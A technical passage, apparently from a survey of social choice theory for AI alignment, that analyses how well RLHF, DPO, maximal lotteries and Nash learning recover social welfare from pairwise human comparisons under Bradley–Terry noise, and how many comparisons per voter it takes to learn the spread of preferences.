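For a particular set of votes, the worst-case distortion may be much lower than the table suggests. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik give an algorithm that calculates which average types are consistent with the votes and finds the output, or the lottery, with the lowest possible distortion. It needs only comparisons, so it also works with partial rankings. They tested it on film ratings, using 100 voters and 25 films at a time, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. In both, the worst-case distortion fell as they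 used more features, even though the theoretical lower limits rise with d. Electing the output with the most first places also did surprisingly well when they judged the winners by the utilities from which they had derived the rankings.

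## One comparison per voter when the outputs are fixed and answers are noisy

If utility is linear and all types have the same length, a developer who can write new outputs for every question can find the best one from a single comparison per voter. Gölz and colleagues studied a developer who must choose from a fixed list. Each voter gives every output a utility between 0 and 1 and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. The outputs have no embeddings, so an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. One comparison per voter can't guarantee the best choice here, and Gölz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a developer might lose.

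### A tie that hides a difference in welfare

Suppose that β = 5 and that 10% of voters value output x at 1 and output y at 0. The other 90% value x at 0 and y at 0.044.

The voters who like x pick it 99.3% of the time. The others barely care, so they pick y only 55.5% of the time. The share of votes for x is 0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.445, or about 50%. But the average utility is 0.1 for x and about 0.04 for y. If we swapped the two outputs' utilities, the vote would still be tied, but y would be the better choice. Even with unlimited voters, we could not identify the better output, because the votes would split the same way in both cases.

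The ratio of about 2.5 comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Near zero, the probability of picking the better output rises by β/4 = 1.25 per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by only 0.493, because it can't exceed 100%. A unit of utility spread thinly over many voters therefore moves the vote 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much as a unit that belongs to one voter. For any β, with σ again standing for the Bradley–Terry curve, this factor is

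F = (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The example gives slightly less than 2.53 because a gap of 0.044 is small but not zero.

F is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 5.00 for β = 10. Noisier voters, who have a lower β, are therefore less of a problem for welfare, although it takes more of them to measure a win rate. As a reasonable worst case, Gölz and colleagues suggest voters who pick a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time, which corresponds to β = 4.6 and F = 2.34.

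### Why no rule can do better than F

With only two outputs, the developer could toss a coin. The expected welfare would then be about 0.07, and the loss would be a factor of 1.43 instead of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues close this loophole by adding more outputs like y. Suppose the list has 100 outputs. One has a value of 1 for 10% of voters, and the other 99 each have a value of 0.044 for the remaining 90%. Voters are indifferent between any two of the 99, and each of the 99 ties with the special output, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way.

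The answers therefore contain no information about which output is special. Whatever rule the developer uses, at least one of the 100 outputs has at most a 1% chance of winning. If that output is the special one, expected welfare is at most 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0396 = 0.040, and the distortion is about 2.49. The distortion approaches F as the list grows and the majority's utility shrinks, provided the share of voters who like the special output is adjusted to keep the votes tied.

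The argument still holds if the developer chooses each pair after seeing all earlier answers, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The answer to every pair on the list is a coin toss, so no choice of pair helps.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A rule called maximal lotteries achieves a distortion of exactly F, so the limit is tight. The rule was designed for a different problem, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Even if every voter has a consistent ranking, majorities may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Choosing any single winner then means overruling a majority that prefers another output.

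A maximal lottery instead chooses an output at random, with probabilities set so that, against any rival, voters prefer the chosen output at least half the time on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and Fishburn. Von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery exists.

Suppose a beats b by 55 to 45, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 65 to 35. The margins are 10, 20 and 30 points. The maximal lottery picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Against a, it draws b half the time and loses by 10 points, and draws c a sixth of the time and wins by 30. Its expected margin against a is therefore zero, as it is against b and c. If one output beats all the others, the lottery always picks that output.

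The proof that this rule achieves F uses the two slopes from the earlier example. For any outputs x and z,

(share preferring x to z) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × (welfare of x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × (welfare of z).

A voter who prefers x by t picks it with probability at most 1/2 + (β/4)t, because the curve is steepest at zero. A voter who prefers z by t picks x with probability at most 1/2 − (σ(β) − 1/2)t, because the curve is at least as far from 50% as the straight line joining its values at t = 0 and t = 1. Since utilities are never negative, both cases satisfy the inequality, and averaging over voters gives the result.

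If x is drawn from the maximal lottery and z is the output with the highest welfare, the left side is at least zero on average. The lottery's expected welfare is therefore at least 1/F of z's welfare.

F doesn't depend on the number of outputs, unlike the guarantees for noise-free elections. The number of voters needed still depends on the number of outputs, because the developer has to estimate win rates for the pairs on the list.

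### How standard training can lose more

RLHF ranks outputs by Borda score, so it can choose badly even when the win rates show that another output is better. The following example, with β = 5, is a rounded version of one by Gölz and colleagues.

| Share of voters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7% | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 84% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| All voters | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.036 |

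Output a wins 53.3% of the votes against c and 50.03% against b, so a maximal lottery would always pick a. But c wins 50.10% against b, slightly more than a does. If 99% of the outputs drawn for comparison are b, that small difference decides the Borda scores, and c comes first even though a's welfare is 3.4 times as high.

With the best choice of numbers, the same construction gives a distortion of 3.48 for β = 5, and roughly β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues also proved an upper limit of F², or 6.4 for β = 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered it to 2F, or 5.1, for Borda scores that count all rivals equally. So if there is no limit on how far training can move the model, the worst-case loss of standard training is at most about twice that of maximal lotteries.

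These results also apply to Arena's leaderboard, which ranks AI models by fitting the same kind of Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. The top-ranked model may not have the highest average usefulness across people and tasks, which is what matters to someone choosing a model from the leaderboard. Gölz and colleagues add that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could make the ranking less reliable.

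### Staying close to the starting model

In training, developers also limit how far the tuned model can drift from the original model. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs the tuned model writes. Moving from an even split between two outputs to always writing one of them gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. Making a very rare output common gives a much larger divergence.

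Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea of maximal lotteries under such a limit. The developer trains a model to produce outputs that voters prefer, at least half the time, to those of any other model within the same limit, and does not give each output a score. In practice, developers train the model against versions of itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift rather than setting a hard limit, but Gölz and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent.

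Under a drift limit, Nash learning still achieves a distortion of F relative to the best model the limit allows. The same proof applies because that model is one of the rivals. RLHF can do much worse because it may have to choose between outputs that voters mostly compared with other outputs.

Suppose β = 5 and 97% of voters value output a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Voters prefer a to b by 71% to 29%, and a has an average utility of 0.19 compared with 0.03 for b. But b beats c 3.6% of the time, while a beats c only 3.2% of the time. If 99% of the outputs drawn for comparison are c, b gets a higher reward than a.

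This does harm only if the model can't learn to write c. Suppose it starts by writing a and b equally often and c so rarely that the drift limit prevents it from learning c. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to b, and welfare is about 6.5 times lower than it could be. Nash learning compares a and b directly and moves to a. In a similar example with β = 10, welfare under RLHF is more than 600 times lower than it could be, while F is only 5.

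In general, the worst case for RLHF under a drift limit grows exponentially with β. It has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in each pair independently. DPO has the same problems because it is equivalent to RLHF in this model. However, the example of exponential growth depends on voters mostly judging outputs that the model rarely produces. It is unknown whether the loss can still be exponential if the compared outputs are drawn from the starting model.

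### More comparisons from the same voter

Borda and maximal lotteries use only win rates. More answers from the same voters make the estimates of those rates more accurate, but F already assumes that the developer knows them exactly. Even ten answers each from a million voters would not break the tie between x and y under either rule.

A Condorcet loser is an output that loses to each of the others. Gölz and colleagues extend the limit to every rule that picks such an output with probability at most 1/m when there are m outputs. If the 99 ordinary outputs in the list of 100 have a value of 0.045 instead of 0.044, the special output wins only 49.9% of its comparisons with each of them. This makes it a Condorcet loser, even though its welfare is still about 2.5 times higher than theirs. These rules can therefore pick the best output with probability at most 1%.

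A similar argument applies to rules that almost always elect an output that beats all the others. Raising the value of just one ordinary output makes it beat all the others, so the rule must then choose it over the special one.

A rule could do better by considering each voter's answers jointly. In the original list, where every comparison is tied, each voter could compare the special output with two different ordinary ones. The 10% who love it will nearly always pick it twice, while the others pick it twice about 20% of the time. If a voter's two errors are independent, 27.7% of all voters pick it both times. The figure for an ordinary output is 25%, so the rule could tell the special one apart.

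The developer needs linked data to see this. The rule must also be able to elect an output that loses a majority vote against every alternative, which is why Gölz and colleagues call such rules "arguably unnatural". But electing such an output is sometimes the right choice if the goal is welfare.

A developer with enough independent answers from one voter about the same pair could work out how strongly that voter feels and would lose no welfare. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repetitions are needed to rank AI models by average utility. Its premise is that platforms may collect huge numbers of comparisons but struggle to get repeated ones from any single person.

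### What noise does to familiar voting rules

Alipour and Goyal studied voters who rank the whole list with Bradley–Terry noise. Each voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the output's utility, then picks each later choice from the remaining outputs in the same way. Each pair in the ranking then follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Noise reverses how several voting rules compare. Without noise, plurality, which elects the output with the most first places, has the best possible order of distortion for a deterministic rule, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no upper limit. With noise, Borda and Copeland have a distortion of at most 2F for any number of outputs, and plurality can be far worse.

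For example, suppose there are 100 outputs and β = 5. 98% of voters value 99 of the outputs at 1 and the last one at 0, while the other 2% have the opposite preferences. The 99 good outputs split the first-place votes, each getting just under 1.0%. The last output gets about 1.2% and wins, although its welfare is 1/49 that of any other output. A pairwise vote would have avoided this, because that output loses to every other one by a wide margin.

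Copeland can elect an output that loses to the best one, but only if it beats some third output that beats or ties with the best one. Applying the limit for two outputs to each of these two comparisons with the third output would give a limit of F². Alipour and Goyal show that the losses can't both be that large, so the limit is 2F. Copeland and Borda need only win rates, so these limits also hold when each voter makes one comparison, as long as the voters together cover every pair.

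| Method | Worst-case distortion without a drift limit | Worst-case distortion with a drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per voter | At least F | At least F |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | F | F |
| RLHF and DPO | At most 2F if all rivals count equally, otherwise at most F²; at least about β for large β | Grows at least exponentially with β; no upper bound if pairs are not drawn independently |
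| Copeland | At most 2F; at least about β for large β | Not studied |
| Most first places | At least about half of e^β or of the number of outputs, whichever is smaller | Not studied |
| One random voter's first choice | Can be close to the number of outputs | Not studied |

Part of the advantage of maximal lotteries comes from their use of chance. Alipour and Goyal proved that any rule that rounds the win rates to a fixed precision and doesn't use a lottery has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Maximal lotteries have a distortion of about β/2.

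### Serving different groups differently

The limit F assumes that everyone gets outputs from the same lottery. But a chatbot often has information about its users, such as their settings or past conversations. Brodkey and colleagues used such information to extend Nash learning to groups of users, still with only one comparison per person.

The algorithm simultaneously guarantees every group on a list a distortion of about F, compared with the best single lottery for that group. The problem is hard because groups may overlap. A person who is both a nurse and a teenager belongs to two groups but can get only one lottery. The number of voters needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

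If group membership doesn't help predict people's preferences, F remains the best possible guarantee. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite output and the drift limit allows that output, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the tie between x and y, a developer who knew each voter's group could give each group its favourite. Average utility would then be 0.14, compared with 0.1 if everyone got x.

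The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the algorithm and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Both are well below the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among a language model's outputs.

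### Reconciling the limit with the linear result

Ge and colleagues' linear result also allows Bradley–Terry noise, but it assumes equal-length types and a free choice of questions, so it doesn't contradict the limit.

We can describe the tie between x and y with embeddings by placing x at (1, 0) and y at (0, 1). The 10% of voters who like x have type (1, 0), and the others have type (0, 0.044). The equal-length assumption rules out this population. If the second type also had length 1, its voters would value y at 1, and y would win about 90% of the votes and have the higher welfare.

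Equal lengths alone don't solve the problem. Suppose the 90% care mostly about a third feature that x and y both lack, and have type (0, 0.044, 0.999). All types have length 1, but the vote between x and y is still tied. The developer can find the average type only by also asking about outputs that differ in the third feature, which isn't possible with a fixed list of two outputs.

Now suppose that types vary in length but the developer can still create any pair. Noise-free answers reveal nothing about length, but with Bradley–Terry noise the developer can recover the average type by comparing outputs that are nearly identical. For small t,

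σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48.

Let the embeddings of the two outputs differ by rq, where q is a direction and r is a small number. A voter of type θ then has a utility gap of r(θ·q). Averaging over voters gives

share preferring the first output ≈ 1/2 + (βr/4)(θ̄·q),

where θ̄ is the average type. If we subtract 1/2 and multiply by 4/(βr), we get θ̄·q, the average utility gap for a full-sized difference q. Strong feelings count in full because the curve is almost straight near zero. Repeating this for d independent directions gives the whole average type, whatever the lengths of the individual types.

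The price is that the votes are close to 50–50, which makes them hard to measure. With T voters, the standard error of the share is about 1/(2√T), so the standard error of the estimated gap is 2/(βr√T). Reaching a standard error of s therefore takes

T = 4 / (β²r²s²)

voters. Halving the difference between the outputs quadruples the number of voters. The table applies this to the 10% and 90% example, with β = 5 and outputs that differ by r times the difference between x and y. The true gap in welfare is 0.060.

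| Size of difference, r | Share preferring the output closer to x | Estimated welfare gap | Voters needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.000 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 0.028 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 51.3% | 0.053 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 50.7% | 0.058 | 160,000 |

A smaller r reduces the error from the curve's bend but makes the estimate noisier. That error shrinks in proportion to r², so reducing it tenfold means making r² ten times smaller, which takes ten times as many voters to keep the standard error the same. Reducing the standard error tenfold as well takes another factor of 100, or 1,000 times as many voters in total. With equal-length types, 100 times as many would be enough.

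In an embedding with many features, random questions already produce small gaps. This makes the answers hard to measure but nearly proportional to utility. With 100 features and β = 5, the estimator from the linear setting, rescaled for small gaps, would give a voter whose type has length 1 only about 5% too little weight compared with a voter who barely cares.

The method relies on the Bradley–Terry curve for tiny differences between texts, where the curve is hardest to check. A real voter may not notice such a difference and may answer at random until it passes some threshold. If so, the curve is flat near zero, and questions about small differences would not detect even preferences that are strong for larger differences.

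The estimate also relies on every voter having the same β. Doubling a voter's β has the same effect on their answers as doubling all their utilities. If careful readers have a higher β than hurried ones, the estimate gives the careful readers more weight, as if they cared more about the outputs.

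## Two comparisons per voter and the spread of opinion

Knowing the average type is enough to maximise social welfare, but very different populations can have the same average type. Suppose there are two features and every type has length 1, so each voter is a point on a circle. In a polarised population, half the voters have type (1, 0) and half (−1, 0). In a diffuse population, types are spread evenly around the circle. The average type is (0, 0) in both, so every output has a social welfare of zero. Every comparison also splits 50–50, because opposite types give opposite answers and we assume that indifferent voters toss a coin.

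The two populations differ in which outputs divide voters. In the polarised population, an output at (1, 0) is worth 1 to half the voters and −1 to the rest, while an output at (0, 1) is worth 0 to everyone. In the diffuse population, both outputs are equally divisive.

In the two-question case, each voter answers questions with directions 45 degrees either side of (1, 0). Voters answer yes to both only if their type is within 45 degrees of (1, 0), which is the case for 50% of the polarised population and 25% of the diffuse one. Each question on its own still splits both populations 50–50, so the new information comes only from how often the two answers go together. The developer can see this only in data that link each voter's two answers.

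Ge and colleagues use a polarised population like this one to prove that one comparison per voter can't identify the second moment. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the problem remains when voters' choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two voters of opposite types pick the first output with probabilities that add up to 1, so an even mix of the two still splits 50–50 on every question.

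### The second moment from pairs of answers

The second moment M₂ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of θᵢθⱼ over all voters. In the polarised population, the entry in row 1 and column 1 is 1 and the others are 0. In the diffuse population, both diagonal entries are 1/2 and the others are 0.

This table gives the spread of utility for any output. The average squared utility of an output φ is the sum of φᵢφⱼ(M₂)ᵢⱼ over all i and j. Subtracting the square of the output's social welfare gives the variance. For the output at (1, 0), the variance is 1 in the polarised population and 1/2 in the diffuse one.

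To estimate M₂, the developer draws two questions q and q′ independently for each voter, and records each answer as 1 or 0. For a single voter, the average of (answer × q) over all questions is c_d θ, as in the calculation of the average type. The same is true of q′. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average of (answer × qᵢ) × (answer′ × q′ⱼ) = c_d θᵢ × c_d θⱼ = c_d² θᵢθⱼ.

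Averaging over voters and dividing by c_d² gives

(M₂)ᵢⱼ = (1/c_d²) × average of (answer × answer′ × qᵢ × q′ⱼ).

If the developer shuffled the data so that the two answers in each pair came from different people, the same formula would give the product of two averages, θ̄ᵢθ̄ⱼ, which is zero for both of our populations. Subtracting this product from the result obtained when both answers come from the same voter gives the covariance of the voters' weights, which measures how much voters differ from one another.

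The argument extends to k questions per voter. The k-th moment M_k contains the average of every product of k weights. To estimate each average, the developer multiplies together each voter's k answers and one coordinate from each question, then averages over voters and divides by c_d^k.

### How many voters the second moment takes

Ge and colleagues prove that the number of voters needed to estimate the second moment grows in proportion to d, apart from a logarithmic factor. It grows at the same rate for the average type, even though M₂ has d² entries. The rates match because they measure error by the largest mistake about any single output of length 1, and the random errors in the entries largely cancel when combined into one output's spread.

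The constant is larger, though. If we record answers as +1 and −1 and adjust the formula to match, getting the error down to 0.1 with 100 features takes roughly 100,000 voters, compared with 16,000 for the average type. Even an error of 0.1 may be too large to be useful. Since every type has length 1, the diagonal entries of M₂ add up to 1. If opinion varies equally in all 100 directions, each diagonal entry is only 0.01, so the developer would learn little from the estimate unless there were a deep split along one or two directions. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 10 million voters. If the developer chooses one output of length 1 in advance, about 25,000 voters are enough to get the same accuracy for that output.

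Slips increase the number of voters needed to estimate the spread of opinion more than the number needed to estimate the average type. If each answer is independently wrong with probability η, a product of two answers keeps (1 − 2η)² of its signal, compared with 1 − 2η for a single answer. With a slip rate of 20%, estimating the average type takes 2.8 times as many voters as it would without slips, estimating the second moment takes 7.7 times as many, and estimating the fourth moment, from four answers per voter, takes 60 times as many. The two questions should be different, though repeating a question, as in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), helps to separate noise from disagreement.

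Under Bradley–Terry noise, halving the differences between outputs multiplies the number of voters needed to estimate the second moment by 16, compared with 4 for the average type.

### When one answer already shows the spread

The impossibility result depends on voters with opposite types. Gautier and Kitamura show that if all types lie on one side of the circle or sphere, one comparison per voter identifies the whole distribution. Single answers determine how much more common each type is than its opposite. If nobody has the opposite type, this difference equals how common the type is.

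All types lie on one side if there is a question that every voter would answer yes to, because two voters with opposite types can't both answer yes. In economics, the question might be whether a buyer prefers a lower price, other things being equal. For chatbots, it might be whether a voter prefers an accurate answer to an inaccurate one that is otherwise the same. If every voter puts at least a little weight on accuracy, a developer could in principle learn from one answer per voter how divided they are about everything else.

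The developer can test the condition by looking for a question that all voters answer the same way, though mistaken answers would make unanimity hard to see. If 1% of voters would answer that question differently from the rest, the method misplaces at most about 2% of the population. A more serious problem is that tiny errors in the measured shares can cause large errors in the estimated distribution. Gautier and Kitamura address this by smoothing the estimate, which blurs its fine detail.

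### Why two answers identify everything

Ge and colleagues proved that a developer needs only two answers from each voter to learn the whole distribution, even though the first k moments never determine the next one.

The proof is easiest to follow on the circle. Describe a voter by the angle t of their type, so that θ = (cos t, sin t), and a question by its angle a. The voter answers yes when a is within 90 degrees of t. Multiply each answer by cos(ja), where j is a whole number, and average over all question angles. The result is

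sin(90° × j) / (πj) × cos(jt).

For j = 1, this is cos(t)/π, which is used to calculate the average type. For j = 3, it is −cos(3t)/(3π), so dividing by −1/(3π) and averaging over voters gives the average of cos(3t). For even j, the result is zero, and the answers give no information about cos(2t) or cos(4t).

Single answers therefore determine every odd moment. For example, θ₁³ = cos³t = (3 cos t + cos 3t)/4, and the developer can calculate the average of each term from single answers.

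Estimating an even moment takes both of a voter's answers. For example, θ₁⁴ is θ₁ × θ₁³, so to estimate its average the developer weights each voter's first answer to give θ₁ on average, weights the second to give θ₁³ on average, and multiplies the two. Any product of an even number of weights can be split into two odd products, so two answers per voter are enough for every even moment.

With more than two features, functions called spherical harmonics replace the cosines, and the rest of the argument is the same. All the moments together determine the distribution, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function of a voter's type as closely as we like. Two populations with the same moments therefore have the same average of every such function, which is possible only if their distributions are the same. Ge and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry noise.

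Two populations can have the same second moment and still differ. For example, the diffuse population has the same first three moments as a population of four equal groups, of types (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). But the average of θ₁⁴ is 3/8 in the diffuse population and 1/2 in the four-group population. The difference shows up directly in voters' answers to pairs of questions. If the questions are 60 degrees either side of (1, 0), 16.7% of the diffuse population answers yes to both, compared with 25% of the four-group population. A few hundred voters would usually be enough to tell the two populations apart.

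### The price of stopping at two

Estimating an unknown distribution is much harder than telling two known ones apart. Ge and colleagues give one bound for developers who ask each voter k questions to learn the k-th moment, and another for those who ask each voter only two questions.

| Moment | Voters with k comparisons each | Voters with two comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Order d | Order d⁸ |
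| Fourth | Order d² | Order d¹⁴ |
| Sixth | Order d³ | Order d²⁰ |

In general, the first bound is of order d^(k/2), with k/2 rounded up, and the second is of order d^(3k+2). For the fourth moment with 100 features, these are 10⁴ and 10²⁸, before multiplying by 1/ε² and other factors. The first bound includes a factor of (2π)^k, so each additional comparison multiplies it by more than six even when the power of d stays the same.

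The two-comparison estimator needs more voters because it divides by very small constants. On the circle, the constant for cos(3t) is a third of the one for cos(t). With d features, the cubic constant is d + 1 times smaller than the linear one, by the formula in Gautier and Kitamura. With 100 features, the estimator therefore multiplies the noise in the cubic part by about 100, and averaging out that noise takes about 10,000 times as many voters.

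These bounds give a sufficient number of voters, but fewer may be enough. The first row of the table shows how loose the general method's bound can be. Both columns assume two questions per voter, but the general method's bound is of order d⁸, while the direct formula needs only order d voters. The direct formula is the better choice for the second moment, but the gap suggests that better analysis could also lower the general method's bound for the fourth moment.

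### Choosing one output from three

A developer can also get a second comparison by adding a third output to the question. A voter who picks a from a, b and c prefers a to both b and c, and the two comparisons are automatically linked because they come from the same answer.

Voters in the two original populations can each be asked to choose among three outputs, at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). In the polarised population, nobody picks the third output, because every voter values one of the others at 1. In the diffuse population, 25% of voters pick it. But in both populations, voters split 50–50 between any two of these outputs.

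Chidambaram and colleagues, drawing on an earlier result in economics, show that one three-way choice per voter identifies the distribution of types under Bradley–Terry-style noise. The outputs must vary enough in their features, and the options a voter sees must not depend on their type. They also state that no finite number of two-way comparisons per voter can do this. However, their proof covers only a single comparison per voter, and Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough when all types have length 1.

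Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three types of voter choosing among personality-test phrases, with two of the types exact opposites. Each voter gave one answer, and the researchers trained a separate model for each type they detected. When the training data used three-way instead of two-way choices, the best model's accuracy in picking the right phrase rose from 51.5% and 55.0% for the two opposite types to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known were still more accurate, at 71–77%.

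Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without embeddings. They assume that utilities for a fixed list of n outputs follow a joint normal distribution and ask whether people who like one output tend to like another. These correlations can be learned from three-way choices but not from two-way choices. The number of answers needed is of order n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the theoretical minimum. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three outputs. Since three outputs have six orderings, γ is at most 1/6, so this factor is at least 6²⁴, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁸. Like the d¹⁴ bound, this one shows how the number of answers grows but is of little use for estimating how many voters a real project would need.

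### Penalising inequality

Once a developer knows the second moment, they can weigh an output's average utility against its spread. Ge and colleagues define risk-adjusted welfare as

average utility − α × standard deviation of utility,

where α sets how much inequality matters.

In the earlier example, 60% of voters care only about warmth and 40% care only about detail. Suppose the developer can choose between a very detailed output, a warm one and a balanced one.

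| Output | Embedding | Average utility | Standard deviation | Risk-adjusted welfare, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Warm | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The detailed output has the highest social welfare, but the balanced one wins once α exceeds about 0.2.

The guarantee proved for risk-adjusted welfare is weaker than the one for social welfare, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the first two moments have an error of at most ε and no embedding is longer than B, the error in risk-adjusted welfare is at most √3 × (α + 1) × B × √ε. With α = 1 and B = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires ε to be about 0.0008 instead of 0.1, which takes about 14,000 times as many voters. The worst case arises for outputs that people barely disagree about, because an error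 of 0.01 in the variance can change a standard deviation from 0 to 0.1 but changes one of 0.5 by only about 0.01.

A more basic objection is that the penalty applies to utilities above the average as well as below it. Suppose one output is worth 0.5 to everyone, and another is worth 1 to a tenth of voters and 0.5 to the rest. Nobody is worse off with the second output. But its average utility is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so with α = 1 it scores 0.40, below the first output's 0.5.

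Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, avoids this problem because it always rises when someone gains and nobody loses. It also favours equality. For example, it is 0.69 when everyone has a utility of 2, but 0.55 when half have 3 and the other half have 1.

A logarithm is not a polynomial, so no finite number of moments gives Nash welfare exactly. Ge and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial of degree k, which needs only the first k moments. If every voter's utility for the output lies between a and b, both positive, the error is at most

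(√r − 1)/(k + 1) × (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k,

where r = b/a. (The published theorem prints this ratio upside down.) For utilities between 1 and 3, the first two moments give Nash welfare to within 0.018, easily enough to choose correctly in the example above. If the highest utility is 100 times the lowest, ten moments still leave a possible error of 0.11.

Nash welfare requires every voter to value the output above zero. In the linear model, this means all types lie on one side of the sphere, so Gautier and Kitamura's result identifies the whole distribution from one noise-free comparison per voter. A second comparison makes the moments easier to estimate but isn't needed to identify Nash welfare. It is needed if utility includes a baseline, such as 1 + θ·φ, because opposite types can then both have positive utility. The baseline can't be inferred from comparisons, so the developer would have to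 assume one.

### A set with something for everyone

A developer could also offer several outputs and let each voter use the one they like best. Ge and colleagues measure the value of a set of outputs by its top-choice welfare, which is the utility each voter gets from their favorite output in the set, averaged over all voters.

Every output has a social welfare of zero in the polarised population, but the set containing (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has a top-choice welfare of 1, since everyone gets an output they value at 1. The set containing (0, 1) and (0, −1) has a top-choice welfare of 0. In the diffuse population, both sets have a top-choice welfare of 0.64. A developer with only one comparison per voter can't tell whether the choice of set matters.

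Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this objective on sushi, using a survey in which everyone ranked the same items. Under a standard model that ignores correlations, the best two-item menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under the model that had learned correlations from three-way choices, it was sea urchin and ordinary tuna. Opinion on sea urchin is divided, and those who like it tend to like tuna less, so the second menu suits people whom the first does not. More people found their favourite on menus of two or three items when the model accounted for correlations. But this typically improved the accuracy of predicting individual choices by at most two percentage points across jokes, films and sushi.

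For sets of any size, Ge and colleagues prove that the first 2Bd/ε moments are enough to come within ε of the best top-choice welfare, up to a constant factor their formula omits. With d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 moments. Estimating the last of these directly would require each voter to answer 2,000 questions. With two questions per voter, the proved bound on the number of voters is of order 100⁶⁰⁰².

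The bound is so high partly because the highest of several utilities has a kink where a voter's favourite changes. Polynomials approximate functions with kinks more slowly than they approximate smooth functions such as the logarithm. The proof also has to cover every function of a voter's type that doesn't change too steeply, however complicated the function is.

For sets of two outputs, a developer can do much better. The higher of two utilities is their average plus half the absolute gap between them. If D is the distance between the two embeddings, the gap x lies between −D and D, and x²/D + D/8 is always within D/8 of |x|. The average of x² depends only on the second moment, so a developer can estimate top-choice welfare by using this polynomial in place of |x|. If no embedding is longer than 1, the estimate is within 0.125 of the truth, however many features there are. For the opposite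 outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it gives 1.125 in the polarised population and 0.625 in the diffuse one, where the true values are 1 and 0.64. With six moments, a better polynomial would be accurate enough to find a pair within 0.1 of the best.

### Asking how strong a preference is

A developer who can ask only one question per voter can still learn about the spread of opinion by asking whether the voter strongly prefers the first output. Ge and colleagues call this a graded query. The voter answers yes if θ·q is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1, where q has length 1.

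With τ = 0.5, voters answer yes if their type is within 60 degrees of q. In the polarised population, 50% answer yes when q = (1, 0) and nobody does when q = (0, 1). In the diffuse population, the share answering yes is 33% for every question. One graded answer per voter is therefore enough to distinguish the two populations. The threshold makes this possible because opposite types no longer have to give opposite answers and can both answer no.

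Ge and colleagues proved that a single graded question per voter identifies the entire distribution for almost every threshold τ. Their method works out each moment of the distribution from the lower ones. At each step it divides by a constant that depends on τ and is zero at certain thresholds.

The threshold of 0.5 is one of these blind spots on the circle. Suppose a population has three equal groups, 120 degrees apart. The voters who answer yes to a question are those within a 120-degree arc, which always contains one of the three groups. Every question therefore gets 33% yes, as in the diffuse population. With τ = 0.6, the arc shrinks to 106 degrees. Some questions then get 33% yes from the three groups and others get 0%, while every question gets about 30% from the diffuse population.

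No threshold is a blind spot for the first two moments, so a developer who needs only the average and the spread can use any threshold. Each higher moment has only a few blind spots, but on the circle every threshold has a blind spot for some moment arbitrarily close to it. Near a blind spot, the method divides by a tiny number, which magnifies the noise. Ge and colleagues therefore give no bound on the number of voters needed and leave that problem open.

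The threshold τ also has to suit the number of features. With 100 features, random questions produce such small utility gaps that fewer than one answer in ten million would reach τ = 0.5, while about one in six would reach τ = 0.1.

Graded questions also require more of the developer and the voters than ordinary comparisons do. The developer must control how far apart the two outputs are, because a voter is more likely to report a strong preference when the outputs differ more. Voters must all mean the same thing by "strongly". If one group uses the word more freely than another, the method will wrongly count that as a difference in taste.

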